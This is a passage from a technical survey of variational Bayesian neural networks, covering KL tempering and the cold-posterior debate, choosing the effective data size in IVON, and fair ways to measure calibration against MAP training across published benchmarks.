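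Warm-up leaves the final objective unchanged, so it helps only if the full ELBO has a better optimum that training would otherwise miss. Trippe and Turner started the means at the true weights, a better start than warm-up could provide, and many units still switched off. If the KL weight stops below 1, the result is a cold posterior. ELBO values computed with different KL weights are not comparable, so a fair test of warm-up compares final values with the KL term at full weight.

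### Two kinds of tempering

Changing the temperature can mean two different things. Cooling the whole posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$. Shrinking only the KL term raises the likelihood to that power and leaves the prior as it was. The corresponding objectives are

$$\text{whole posterior: } \mathbb{E}_q[L(w) - \log p(w)] - T\,H(q), \qquad \text{KL term only: } \mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

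As the temperature $T$ goes to zero, cooling the whole posterior removes the entropy term and leaves the MAP objective. If $T$ scales only the KL term, the prior disappears as well, which leaves maximum likelihood.

Both limits have closed forms in the one-weight regression. Cooling the whole posterior keeps the mean at 1.6 and gives a variance of $T/5$. Shrinking the KL term gives a mean of $8/(4+T)$ and a variance of $T/(4+T)$.

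| $T$ | $\lambda$ | Whole posterior: mean | Variance | KL term only: mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 1.95 | 0.024 |
| → 0 | → ∞ | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The limits, 1.6 and 2, are the MAP and maximum likelihood estimates, respectively. At $T = 4$, the KL-only columns show the result of mistakenly adding the full KL term to the average loss.

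If a weight has no effect on the training loss, shrinking the KL term leaves it with the prior variance $\tau^2$ at any positive temperature, whereas cooling the whole posterior reduces its variance to $T\tau^2$. Cooling therefore makes the network more certain about the weight even though the data provides no evidence about it. In a deep classifier, the maximum likelihood limit may not exist, because once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer keeps lowering the loss. With a very small KL term, the weights can therefore grow for as long as training runs.

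With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior is the same as shrinking the KL term and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. IVON takes a weight-decay coefficient $\delta$ instead of a prior variance, and the corresponding prior variance is $1/(\lambda\delta)$. Raising $\lambda$ with $\delta$ fixed therefore shrinks the KL term and narrows the prior, which cools the whole posterior. To shrink only the KL term, the user has to lower $\delta$ by the same factor.

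### The cold-posterior dispute

By 2020, cooling was common in Bayesian deep learning. Wenzel and colleagues list variational papers with KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and they knew of no published network that performed well at a temperature of 1. To test whether the posterior itself was at fault, they cooled the whole posterior and sampled from it instead of fitting a $q$. Their sampler adds noise to gradient steps so that the weights move around the posterior and do not settle at a minimum.

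The main test used a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with a standard Gaussian prior and random flips and crops of the training images. At a temperature of 1, the averaged predictions were 88.2 per cent accurate, compared with 92.2 per cent for a single network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better accuracy and negative log-likelihood than a temperature of 1. Even at 0.0001, the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved expected calibration error on both tasks.

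If the true posterior predicts worse than one ordinary network, approximating it more closely is a questionable goal. Wenzel and colleagues therefore carefully checked their sampler for errors. On 100 synthetic examples, it agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at a temperature of 1, as they should when the model is correct. Neither changing the batch size nor extrapolating to an infinite number of sampled networks removed the effect on real data.

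Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached a different result with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of practical size. Their sampler computed every gradient on the full dataset and used an accept-or-reject step to correct simulation errors. For CIFAR-10, they used 512 of Google's TPU processors and 40,960 images. They collected 720 samples, each of which required about 70,000 gradient computations.

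At a temperature of 1, the averaged predictions had better accuracy and log-likelihood than a single trained network or an ensemble of 50. On IMDB, where temperatures from 0.03 to 10 were tested, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors had slightly better expected calibration error.

Izmailov and colleagues had left out data augmentation, the random flips and crops, because it makes the likelihood itself random. They then tested its effect using the sampler and code of Wenzel and colleagues. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent, with NLL in brackets. Filter response normalisation is an alternative to batch normalisation that normalises each image separately.

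| Normalisation | Augmentation | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 (0.38) | 91.1 (0.28) |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 (0.43) | 89.6 (0.32) |
| Batch | No | 86.9 (0.40) | 85.2 (0.48) |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 (0.47) | 80.8 (0.57) |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three without. This is good evidence that augmentation causes most of the effect on CIFAR-10. The best network in the table used both augmentation and cooling, though, so this is not a reason to avoid cooling.

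Some of the disagreement remains. Wenzel and colleagues also ran a version without data augmentation or batch normalisation. Its accuracy was 87.8 per cent at a temperature of 0.019 and 87.1 per cent at a temperature of 1, and its NLL was almost the same at both.

Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, because that experiment used none. Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code on IMDB with its default settings and got 85.5 per cent accuracy at a temperature of 1, compared with 81 per cent in the original paper. They also note that such samplers tend to spread too widely, because they skip the accept-or-reject step and add minibatch noise. Cooling would partly compensate for that. The text result is therefore weaker evidence against the posterior than the image result.

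### Competing explanations

#### Data augmentation

Augmentation gives the network more information than the $N$ original examples, but the usual likelihood is still weighted for $N$ examples. Wenzel and colleagues padded each image by four pixels on each side, then randomly cropped it back to its original size and randomly flipped it, which allows 162 versions. The versions of one image are nearly identical, so the right $\lambda$ should be between $N$ and $162N$.

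There is no agreed rule for choosing the effective dataset size under data augmentation. Osawa and colleagues multiplied the dataset size by 5 or 10 when they trained with VOGN. Izmailov and colleagues consider some cooling reasonable, because more data should concentrate the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues disagree, because in their analysis the augmented loss is a bound on the loss of a model that averages over the random augmentations, and in that model the dataset size should stay at $N$.

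#### Curated labels

Another explanation is how people build datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if three independent labellers agree. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three choose it is $0.9^3 = 0.73$. The log-likelihood of the agreed label is then three times that of a single label, which corresponds to a temperature of one third. A complete model would also account for the images that the labellers disagreed about, but those are not in the dataset.

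The argument is plausible, but the augmentation experiment is evidence against curation being the main cause on CIFAR-10. All four rows of the table use labels from the same dataset, so an effect of curation should also appear without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues did find a small gain in their unaugmented run, so curation may still make a minor contribution. A more direct test would be to train on labels from single annotators and see whether the best temperature moves towards 1.

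#### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their standard Gaussian prior and found that each one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, so the prior is a poor description of anyone's beliefs about image classifiers. They also found that deeper and wider networks performed best at lower temperatures, as one might expect if the prior does more damage in larger networks.

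However, the effect remained at every prior variance they tried, so the width of the prior alone does not explain it. At a temperature of 1, Izmailov and colleagues got better results than ordinary training with every prior variance they tested. The shape of the prior also mattered little. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6 per cent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 per cent with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9 per cent with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. These experiments do not rule out larger gains from a prior designed around functions.

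#### Underfitting

Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that wide mean-field networks are excessively regularised and suggest, without testing it, that a smaller KL weight may undo this. Such a correction could not explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, whose sampler has no mean-field approximation, but it is a good candidate explanation for results from ELBO training.

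The KL budget roughly indicates the size of the correction. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the budget is large enough to narrow every weight's distribution to a tenth of the prior's width only if $\lambda$ is at least $4.3N$, which is close to the factors that Osawa and colleagues used. Harvey and colleagues' reweighting for fine-tuning goes further and amounts to setting $\lambda$ to the number of weights.

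The same reasoning applies to the two-layer linear network that Zhang and Randrianarisoa analysed in 2026. The width above which all the means collapse to zero is proportional to $N^2$. If only the KL term shrinks, $\lambda$ replaces $N$, so a temperature of 0.1 raises that width a hundredfold.

ELBO training does not always need cooling. Shen and colleagues mostly kept $\lambda$ close to $N$, and their 50-layer network reached 77.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when trained with IVON, against 76.6 per cent with stochastic gradient descent. However, IVON fits a Gaussian around one solution, so this result does not show whether the full posterior predicts well.

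### Choosing λ in practice

Shen and colleagues recommend starting with $\lambda = N$. They raise it mainly when fine-tuning transformers on very small datasets, where they found a larger value can improve results and stabilise short runs. Training becomes unstable if $\lambda$ is too small, because the weights are noisy, but too large a value collapses the variances, so averaging over the posterior no longer adds much.

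When there are few examples, setting $\lambda = N$ can make the initial noise large enough to swamp the small weights of a pre-trained network, and a short training run may end before the variances adjust. Chen's $\lambda$ of ten million avoided this problem.

The validation NLL of averaged predictions is a sensible criterion for choosing $\lambda$, because accuracy often changes little with the spread of $q$. The search should keep either $\delta$ or the prior variance fixed throughout, since fixing one gives a different kind of tempering from fixing the other.

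#### Cooling at prediction time

A user can also change $\lambda$ without retraining by keeping the means and rescaling the variances. Cong and colleagues note that lowering $\lambda$ after training makes a language model's outputs more diverse, which can help when combining answers from several sampled models.

A larger $\lambda$ may help when the inputs differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues added random noise to MNIST test images and compared networks sampled from the posterior with an ordinarily trained network. At a high noise level, the ordinary network was nearly 60 per cent accurate, while a single network sampled at a temperature of 1 was only about 20 per cent accurate. Averaging many samples did not eliminate the difference, but lowering the sampling temperature to 0.001 did. All the methods performed similarly on clean images.

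Cong and colleagues tried a milder version on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA and IVON on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and tested it on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. They multiplied $\lambda$ by 2, 5 or 10 only at prediction time. The table shows accuracy and ECE in per cent, averaged over the five subjects.

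| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, one network | 42.1 | 34.2 | 2.16 |
| IVON, original $\lambda$ | 41.8 | 12.0 | 1.27 |
| IVON, $\lambda \times 2$ | 42.3 | 13.4 | 1.28 |
| IVON, $\lambda \times 5$ | 42.9 | 12.1 | 1.28 |
| IVON, $\lambda \times 10$ | 42.8 | 11.9 | 1.28 |
| IVON, mean prediction | 42.4 | 13.1 | 1.29 |

Cooling by a factor of 5 raised accuracy from 41.8 to 42.9 per cent and left ECE almost unchanged. The gain is uncertain. Over five training runs, the standard errors for single subjects ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the 1.1-point difference would have a standard error of about 0.8. The true standard error may be smaller because the same trained networks were used at each setting.

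ECE also rises and then falls as $\lambda$ grows, which looks more like noise than a trend. The choice between AdamW and IVON affected ECE and NLL far more than any change of temperature did. Trying a few values of $\lambda$ at prediction time takes little compute and is worthwhile, but the values should come from validation data, not the test subjects.

### Whether a tuned λ is still Bayesian

Wenzel and colleagues argue that a cold posterior departs sharply from Bayesian inference. Using a temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting each observation ten times, although the repeats add no new information. If this improves predictions, they would rather find the fault in the prior, the likelihood or the inference than hide it by adjusting the temperature.

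Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior under a different likelihood, $p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}$. Wenzel and colleagues object that these powers do not sum to 1 over the classes. With two classes and a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82, while two probabilities of 0.5 become 0.25 each and sum to 0.5. The sum depends on the weights, so failing to divide by it changes the posterior. An extra outcome can absorb the missing probability, but Wenzel and colleagues reject this as non-Bayesian if everyone knows it cannot occur.

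That reply is less convincing for curated data, where the extra outcome naturally represents images that the labellers disagreed on and discarded. The objection does not apply to regression with fixed Gaussian noise, because raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ is the same as assuming a noise variance of $T\sigma^2$, and the normalising constant does not depend on the weights. To be consistent, the user should then also make predictions with the smaller noise variance.

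Defenders of tempering also point out that the models are misspecified, which Shen and colleagues mention as a reason to choose a $\lambda$ other than $N$. But statisticians who temper for this reason have usually raised the temperature above 1 to keep a wrong model from becoming too confident too quickly, so their work gives little support to temperatures far below 1.

Calling a tempered posterior Bayesian is most justified when the user can derive $\lambda$ from how the data arose, for example from the number of labellers. A $\lambda$ chosen because it predicts best on validation data is an ordinary tuning parameter, like weight decay in MAP training. It can still give good predictions, but the width of $q$ no longer measures the uncertainty about the weights that the prior and data imply.

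Tuning also affects model comparison, because the objective can exceed the log evidence when the KL term is multiplied by a temperature below 1. In the one-weight regression, the objective rises to −4.68 nats as the temperature goes to zero, while the log evidence is −7.08. ELBO comparisons between models should therefore use values recomputed with the KL term at full weight.

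## Measuring calibration after training

ELBO training is harder to tune than MAP training and, with posterior averaging, takes much more computation per prediction. Users mainly hope that it will improve calibration, but experimental results conflict. On CIFAR-10, with networks of the same size, one research group found that IVON had a much lower NLL than ordinary training, and another found a much higher one. In a PhD thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), Miani judges that Bayesian deep learning still generally performs worse than standard deep learning, and that very simple weight distributions have little or no advantage over a single network. Much of the conflict in results comes from differences in how researchers tuned the methods and made predictions.

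### A procedure for a fair comparison

The comparison needs separate training, validation and test data. Every choice below uses the validation data, and the test data are used only at the end.

1. Tune the MAP network properly. Try stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as well as AdamW, search over the learning rate and weight decay, and stop early if the validation NLL starts to rise.
2. Give the ELBO method the same tuning effort, measured in runs or computing time. If the best value of a setting lies at the edge of the search range, extend the range.
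3. Train each chosen configuration with several random seeds, ideally five or more, and report the spread.
4. Make predictions with the MAP network, with the mean of $q$ and with an average over draws from $q$. State the number of draws.
5. Fit a separate temperature, explained below, for each of these predictors. Report results with and without it.
6. Report accuracy, NLL and ECE, with the number of bins used for ECE.
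7. Keep everything fixed, including the temperatures, and repeat the measurements on data that differ from the training data.

Step 4 separates the effect of training from the effect of averaging, which papers often report as one. The MAP network and the mean of $q$ each predict with a single network, so a difference between them comes from training. The effect of averaging is the difference between the mean of $q$ and the average over draws, since both come from the same training run.

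ECE should be reported with NLL because a network that does no better than guessing can have a very low ECE. When Shen and colleagues varied IVON's initial curvature $h_0$ on CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest ECE (0.003) had 9.9 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 2.303, the same NLL as assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier's last layer produces one number $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their 2017 paper on calibration, first divides all the logits by one positive number $c$:

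$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/c)}.$$

This temperature changes how confident the finished network's predictions are without changing its weights, and is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. A value above 1 lowers the confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The user picks the $c$ with the lowest NLL on the validation data, which takes little time because the logits need computing only once.

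Suppose a two-class network always predicts with 95 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time. Its logits differ by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, whereas 80 per cent confidence corresponds to a difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The best $c$ is therefore $2.94/1.39 = 2.12$, which lowers the ECE from 0.15 to zero and the NLL from 0.64 to 0.50 without changing any weights.

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it cannot fix a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it does not help identify unfamiliar ones. A temperature that suits the validation data may also be wrong for other kinds of data. Posterior averaging has the best chance of a real advantage in these cases.

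With posterior averaging, the simplest approach is to average the probabilities, raise each average to the power $1/c$, and rescale the results to sum to 1. For a single network, this is the same as dividing the logits by $c$. Dividing each sampled network's logits by $c$ before averaging gives different probabilities and can change the predicted class.

Both methods need this step because averaging itself lowers confidence. For any input, the highest probability in the averaged prediction is never above the average of the drawn networks' highest probabilities. If the drawn networks are overconfident, averaging therefore improves ECE partly by lowering confidence, which rescaling by a single number could also do for the MAP network.

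IVON's settings also affect calibration directly. As Shen and colleagues raised $h_0$ from 0.2 to 5, accuracy stayed between 92.3 and 92.7 per cent, while ECE varied from 0.007 to 0.033. Tuning $h_0$ for IVON without fitting a temperature for MAP gives IVON a calibration control that MAP lacks. Shen and colleagues report no results with temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of IVON's advantage would remain with it.

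### Training and averaging in the IVON experiments

Shen and colleagues report predictions at the posterior mean separately from predictions averaged over 64 posterior draws. The table gives test NLL, with ECE in brackets. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and PreResNet-110 is much deeper than the other networks.

| Data and network | AdamW | SGD | IVON, mean prediction | IVON, 64 draws |
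|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.018 (0.066) | 0.917 (0.038) | 0.884 (0.035) | 0.869 (0.022) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3.357 (0.278) | 1.083 (0.113) | 1.284 (0.152) | 0.912 (0.021) |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 2.893 (0.258) | 1.204 (0.137) | 1.149 (0.136) | 0.884 (0.030) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 6.823 (0.421) | 1.811 (0.138) | 1.776 (0.150) | 1.528 (0.019) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 2.387 (0.121) | 1.989 (0.020) | 2.014 (0.020) | 2.017 (0.060) |
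| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.589 (0.074) | 0.288 (0.040) | 0.256 (0.034) | 0.219 (0.008) |

Calibration depends heavily on the choice of MAP optimiser. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, going from AdamW to averaged IVON lowers ECE from 0.278 to 0.021, but switching from AdamW to SGD gives nearly two thirds of that reduction. The proportion is about the same on ImageNet. Comparing IVON only with AdamW would therefore overstate the benefit of the ELBO, since MAP training with SGD can also provide most of the improvement.

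On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, all of IVON's gain over SGD comes from averaging predictions over posterior samples. With only the posterior mean, IVON has higher NLL and ECE than SGD, but averaging more than makes up for both. On ImageNet, the training itself seems to help. The posterior mean alone achieves about two thirds of the reduction in NLL from SGD to averaged IVON, although the SGD runs varied enough to make this split uncertain. Most of the reduction in ECE still comes from averaging.

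Averaging made calibration worse for ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, tripling the ECE and leaving the NLL unchanged. This network has only about 272,000 weights and classified about half of the test images correctly. Its mean prediction was already well calibrated, so averaging probably made it underconfident by lowering its confidence further. A temperature below 1 would correct that.

Results on text varied more. Shen and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to classify news articles and film reviews. On the news articles, the NLL was 0.386 for SGD, 0.233 for IVON's mean prediction and 0.231 for the average, so almost all of the gain came from training rather than averaging. On the film reviews, averaging lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points and raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568, above SGD's 0.468.

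Even with averaging, the ELBO does not guarantee a gain, because the benefit also depends on the optimiser. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, Bayes by Backprop and IVON fitted the same kind of $q$ from the same starting distribution, and Shen and colleagues averaged 64 draws from each. Bayes by Backprop's NLL of 0.289 was no better than SGD's, and its ECE of 0.053 was worse. VOGN came close to IVON, with an NLL of 0.226 and the same ECE of 0.008.

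#### Why AdamW did so badly

Shen and colleagues attribute AdamW's poor results on the smaller datasets to overfitting during 200 passes through the data. Their settings make this likely. They tuned each method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, reused nearly all the settings for the other CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks, and gave every optimiser a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0002. The decay scales with the learning rate, which was at most 0.002 for AdamW. Over the 200,000 steps of a CIFAR run, with the learning rate falling gradually to zero, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 4 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent at SGD's learning rate of 0.1.

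AdamW therefore ran with almost no weight decay, which in MAP terms means almost no prior. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set AdamW's weight decay to 0.1, and the gap between AdamW and SGD was much smaller, though the larger dataset may also have helped narrow it. SGD is the better MAP baseline in these experiments, but a well-tuned AdamW would probably have come closer to it.

The architecture can also favour one method. Shen and colleagues report that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, and their ImageNet network used filter response normalisation with every optimiser. Someone who trains only with MAP can choose whichever normalisation gives the best result, so a fair comparison should allow the same choice for the MAP baseline.

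### How many draws to average

The gain from extra draws shrinks quickly. Let $p$ be the probability that one drawn network gives the correct class, and let $\bar p$ be its average over $q$. If $\bar p_S$ is the average over $S$ draws, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \bar p_S] \approx -\log \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2S\,\bar p^2}.$$

The last term is the loss from using too few draws, and doubling the draws halves it. If $p$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this loss is 0.08 nats with one draw, 0.01 with eight and about 0.001 with 64.

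Shen and colleagues saw this pattern with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Averaging more draws lowered the NLL below that of the mean prediction, and then the curve levelled off. Accuracy improved less. For GPT-2, averaging lowered the validation loss only with more than eight draws. A user who can use only four draws in a deployed system should therefore run the comparison with four, since results from 64 may not apply.

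### A benchmark in which IVON did worse

Fadel and colleagues compared MAP training, IVON and their own method, VIKING, on five image datasets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They averaged 20 draws for each ELBO method and trained each network three times. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with NLL in brackets.

| Dataset | MAP | IVON | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 (0.070) | 98.9 (0.043) | 99.1 (0.055) |
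| FashionMNIST | 88.3 (0.410) | 89.7 (0.335) | 90.0 (0.332) |
| SVHN | 94.7 (0.201) | 94.3 (0.302) | 96.0 (0.177) |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 (0.536) | 83.5 (0.817) | 87.7 (0.407) |
| Imagenette | 85.2 (0.481) | 87.6 (0.656) | 88.7 (0.403) |

VIKING had a lower NLL than MAP on all five datasets. IVON did better than MAP on the two sets of small greyscale images and worse on the three sets of colour photographs. The gaps on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are about eight and five standard errors, too large to be explained by variation between training runs. On Imagenette, IVON's NLL varied so much between runs that the gap is only about two standard errors.

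The CIFAR-10 result is the easiest to compare with Shen and colleagues' result, because both groups used a residual network with about 272,000 weights.

| CIFAR-10, about 272,000 weights | Shen and colleagues | Fadel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IVON learning rate | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 100 |
| Batch size | 50 | 16 |
| Initial curvature $h_0$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draws per prediction | 64 | 20 |
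| MAP accuracy | 91.9 (SGD), 90.0 (AdamW) | 82.4 |
| IVON accuracy | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| IVON NLL | 0.219 | 0.817 |

#### Possible causes

The learning rate is the most obvious possible cause. Shen and colleagues advise starting IVON on residual networks with a rate that works for SGD, or slightly higher. Fadel and colleagues tried only 0.001 and 0.0001, which are typical rates for Adam. Their grid had 12 combinations for IVON, compared with 72 for VIKING. The same IVON combination performed best on all four datasets they searched. It had the highest learning rate, the smallest batch size and the largest number of passes in the grid, so the best settings probably lay outside it.

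A low learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. On Imagenette, Fadel and colleagues trained IVON at a rate of 0.1, chosen without an extensive search, and it was more accurate than MAP but had a higher NLL. IVON was also underconfident on CIFAR-10, with an average confidence of 76.3 per cent and an accuracy of 83.5 per cent, while the MAP network was overconfident, with 86.9 per cent confidence and 82.4 per cent accuracy. Fitting a temperature to each could narrow or even reverse the NLL gap, but Fadel and colleagues report no temperature scaling either.

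The two groups also disagree about IVON's uncertainty on a toy regression problem with a gap in the training data. Shen and colleagues found that it behaved well in the gap, while Fadel and colleagues found it uninformative. The settings may again explain the difference. Fadel and colleagues used ten data points, 5,000 passes and an $h_0$ of 15. With one update per pass and the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.99999, the standard deviations would stay near their starting value of about 0.08 regardless of the data.

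#### How much VIKING gained over MAP

The MAP baseline on CIFAR-10 was weak. Fadel and colleagues describe grid searches for VIKING and IVON but not for MAP, and they describe standardising the images but no random flips or crops. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, reports a stronger MAP baseline on CIFAR-10, also a residual network, with an accuracy of 89.4 per cent and an NLL of 0.422. VIKING's NLL of 0.407 is only slightly better, and its accuracy is lower. The comparison is rough because the architectures may differ in detail.

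The benchmark table in Fadel and colleagues' paper mixes results from the two sets of MAP networks. The MAP row comes from the weaker set, but the rows for several methods that add uncertainty to a trained network match Miani and colleagues' figures, so those methods started from the stronger set.

VIKING also had advantages unrelated to its covariance. It started from a network already trained by maximum likelihood for 20 or 50 passes, whereas IVON started from scratch. On CIFAR-10, VIKING weighted its KL term by 0.000001. If the program averaged the loss over examples, this corresponds to an effective data size $\lambda$ of one million, or 20 times the number of training images. If it summed the loss over each batch of 32, $\lambda$ was 640 times the number of images. IVON used the standard $\lambda = N$. A fair test of the covariance would give both methods the same starting network and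 the same search over $\lambda$.

#### The ECE figures in this benchmark

The ECE figures that Fadel and colleagues report cannot all be values of the standard measure. For any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the error rate plus the average shortfall of confidence from 1:

$$|\mathrm{acc}(B) - \mathrm{conf}(B)| \le (1 - \mathrm{acc}(B)) + (1 - \mathrm{conf}(B)).$$

Averaging over the bins, weighted by size, gives the same limit for the whole test set. The MAP network on MNIST had an accuracy of 0.986 and an average confidence of 0.996, so its ECE is at most $0.014 + 0.004 = 0.018$, but the reported value is 0.247. The reported MNIST values for IVON (0.077) and VIKING (0.096) also exceed their limits of 0.021 and 0.017.

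Fadel and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues for the measure but give no formula in the main text or the appendix. They may have averaged the gaps without weighting the bins by size, which could explain the result for MAP. If 99 per cent of the predictions fall in a top bin with a gap of 0.01, and the other nine bins share the rest, with gaps of 0.3 each, the standard ECE is 0.013 but the unweighted average is 0.27. The unweighted average is close to the reported figure for MAP, but only the evaluation code could confirm how that figure was calculated.

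The figures from Miani and colleagues have a larger problem because they contradict each other. Their MAP network on MNIST had an accuracy of 0.977 and an average confidence of 0.981, which limits the ECE to 0.042, but the reported ECE is 0.787. They also report a Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, of 1.775, when the same accuracy and confidence limit it to about 0.08. Fully confident predictions scored against random labels would average 1.8, so the code may have paired predictions with the wrong labels when computing these measures.

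Accuracy, average confidence and NLL do not have this inconsistency. The gap between accuracy and average confidence is also a lower bound on the standard ECE. On CIFAR-10 this bound is 0.045 for MAP, 0.072 for IVON and 0.016 for VIKING. These bounds are not enough to rank the methods by ECE, because the true values could be much higher.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted inputs

Good calibration on ordinary test data does not guarantee good calibration on other data, so the last step of the procedure needs separate tests. One test, which Däubener and Fischer also used, checks whether the network is less certain about images from a different dataset. The usual metric, AUROC, is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

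Shen and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers from SVHN and on photographs of flowers. Replacing SGD with IVON raised AUROC from 0.867 to 0.892 on the house numbers and from 0.863 to 0.890 on the flowers. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the share of flower images wrongly accepted fell from 22.1 to 17.8 per cent. VOGN did about as well as IVON on both datasets. The improvement over SGD is consistent but modest.

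In the benchmark by Fadel and colleagues, AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images follows the same pattern as the NLL. For networks trained on FashionMNIST and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC was 0.728 for MAP, 0.801 for IVON and 0.898 for VIKING. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, it was 0.778 for MAP, 0.714 for IVON and 0.805 for VIKING. If IVON's training on CIFAR-10 went badly, we would expect it to detect unfamiliar images poorly there too.

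The uncertainty score should also be the same for every method, because the choice of score can create or remove an apparent advantage, as in Däubener and Fischer's experiments. Fadel and colleagues scored IVON and VIKING by the variance of the predicted probabilities between draws, which is always zero for a MAP network. The entropy of the final prediction works for every method.

Calibration can also be tested on images from the training classes that have been corrupted with blur, noise or similar damage. Accuracy, NLL and ECE still apply because the classes are the same. Shen and colleagues used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with five levels of damage. IVON did best at low levels, but SWAG clearly overtook it at high levels. SWAG estimates its weight distribution from weights collected during the last part of ordinary training. Testing at only one level of damage could have favoured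 either method.

### Width, depth and activation function

A comparison on one architecture may not carry over to another. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks of varying architecture to a simple dataset of 500 noisy observations of the curve $x^2\sin(10x)$, using mean-field ELBO training and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They did not include MAP training, so their results show when a mean-field $q$ works but not whether it beats a point estimate.

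For regression, one measure of calibration is coverage, the share of test values that fall inside the model's 95 per cent intervals. A well-calibrated model has a coverage of 95 per cent. Coverage is worth computing for both the noisy observations and the underlying curve, because a MAP network with a noise model can cover the observations reasonably well even though its interval for the curve has zero width.

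The mean-field networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units returned to the prior regardless of the data, as Coker and colleagues' theorem predicts. ReLU networks of the same width did not do this. HMC was more accurate than mean-field training at every width and with both activation functions, but its intervals for the curve were more often too narrow.

As the number of layers rose from one to six, with 20 units in each, mean-field ReLU networks generally improved in both accuracy and coverage, while HMC with ReLU became less accurate. HMC should approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough, so its poor results here probably mean that the sampler had not explored the posterior well, as Sheinkman and Wade suggest. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a mean-field Gaussian gives better uncertainty estimates than the exact posterior.

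They also trained on the middle of the curve and tested outside it. HMC's coverage there was close to zero with wide networks, and mean-field ReLU networks did better. But with 200 units, neither method's uncertainty grew outside the training range as it should have. Averaging over weights does not by itself make predictions more uncertain on new inputs, so anyone who needs this has to test for it on the architecture they plan to use.

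Sheinkman and Wade left out test log-likelihood because a better value does not always mean a closer approximation to the posterior or a smaller prediction error. This objection is sensible when the goal is to judge the approximation. A NeurIPS 2021 competition measured approximation quality directly by comparing each entry's predictions with those of very long HMC runs. The winning entry averaged several networks trained with an early version of IVON, and Shen and colleagues report that it agreed with HMC on 78.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 predictions. For someone choosing between MAP and ELBO training to get better probabilities, test NLL is more relevant than agreement with HMC.

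## Adding uncertainty after MAP training

Much of IVON's gain in calibration came from averaging over draws, which requires only a distribution to draw from. A user can build one around the result of ordinary MAP training instead of learning it during training, or can train several MAP networks and average their predictions. The first approach also works on a network that someone else has trained.

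### The Laplace approximation

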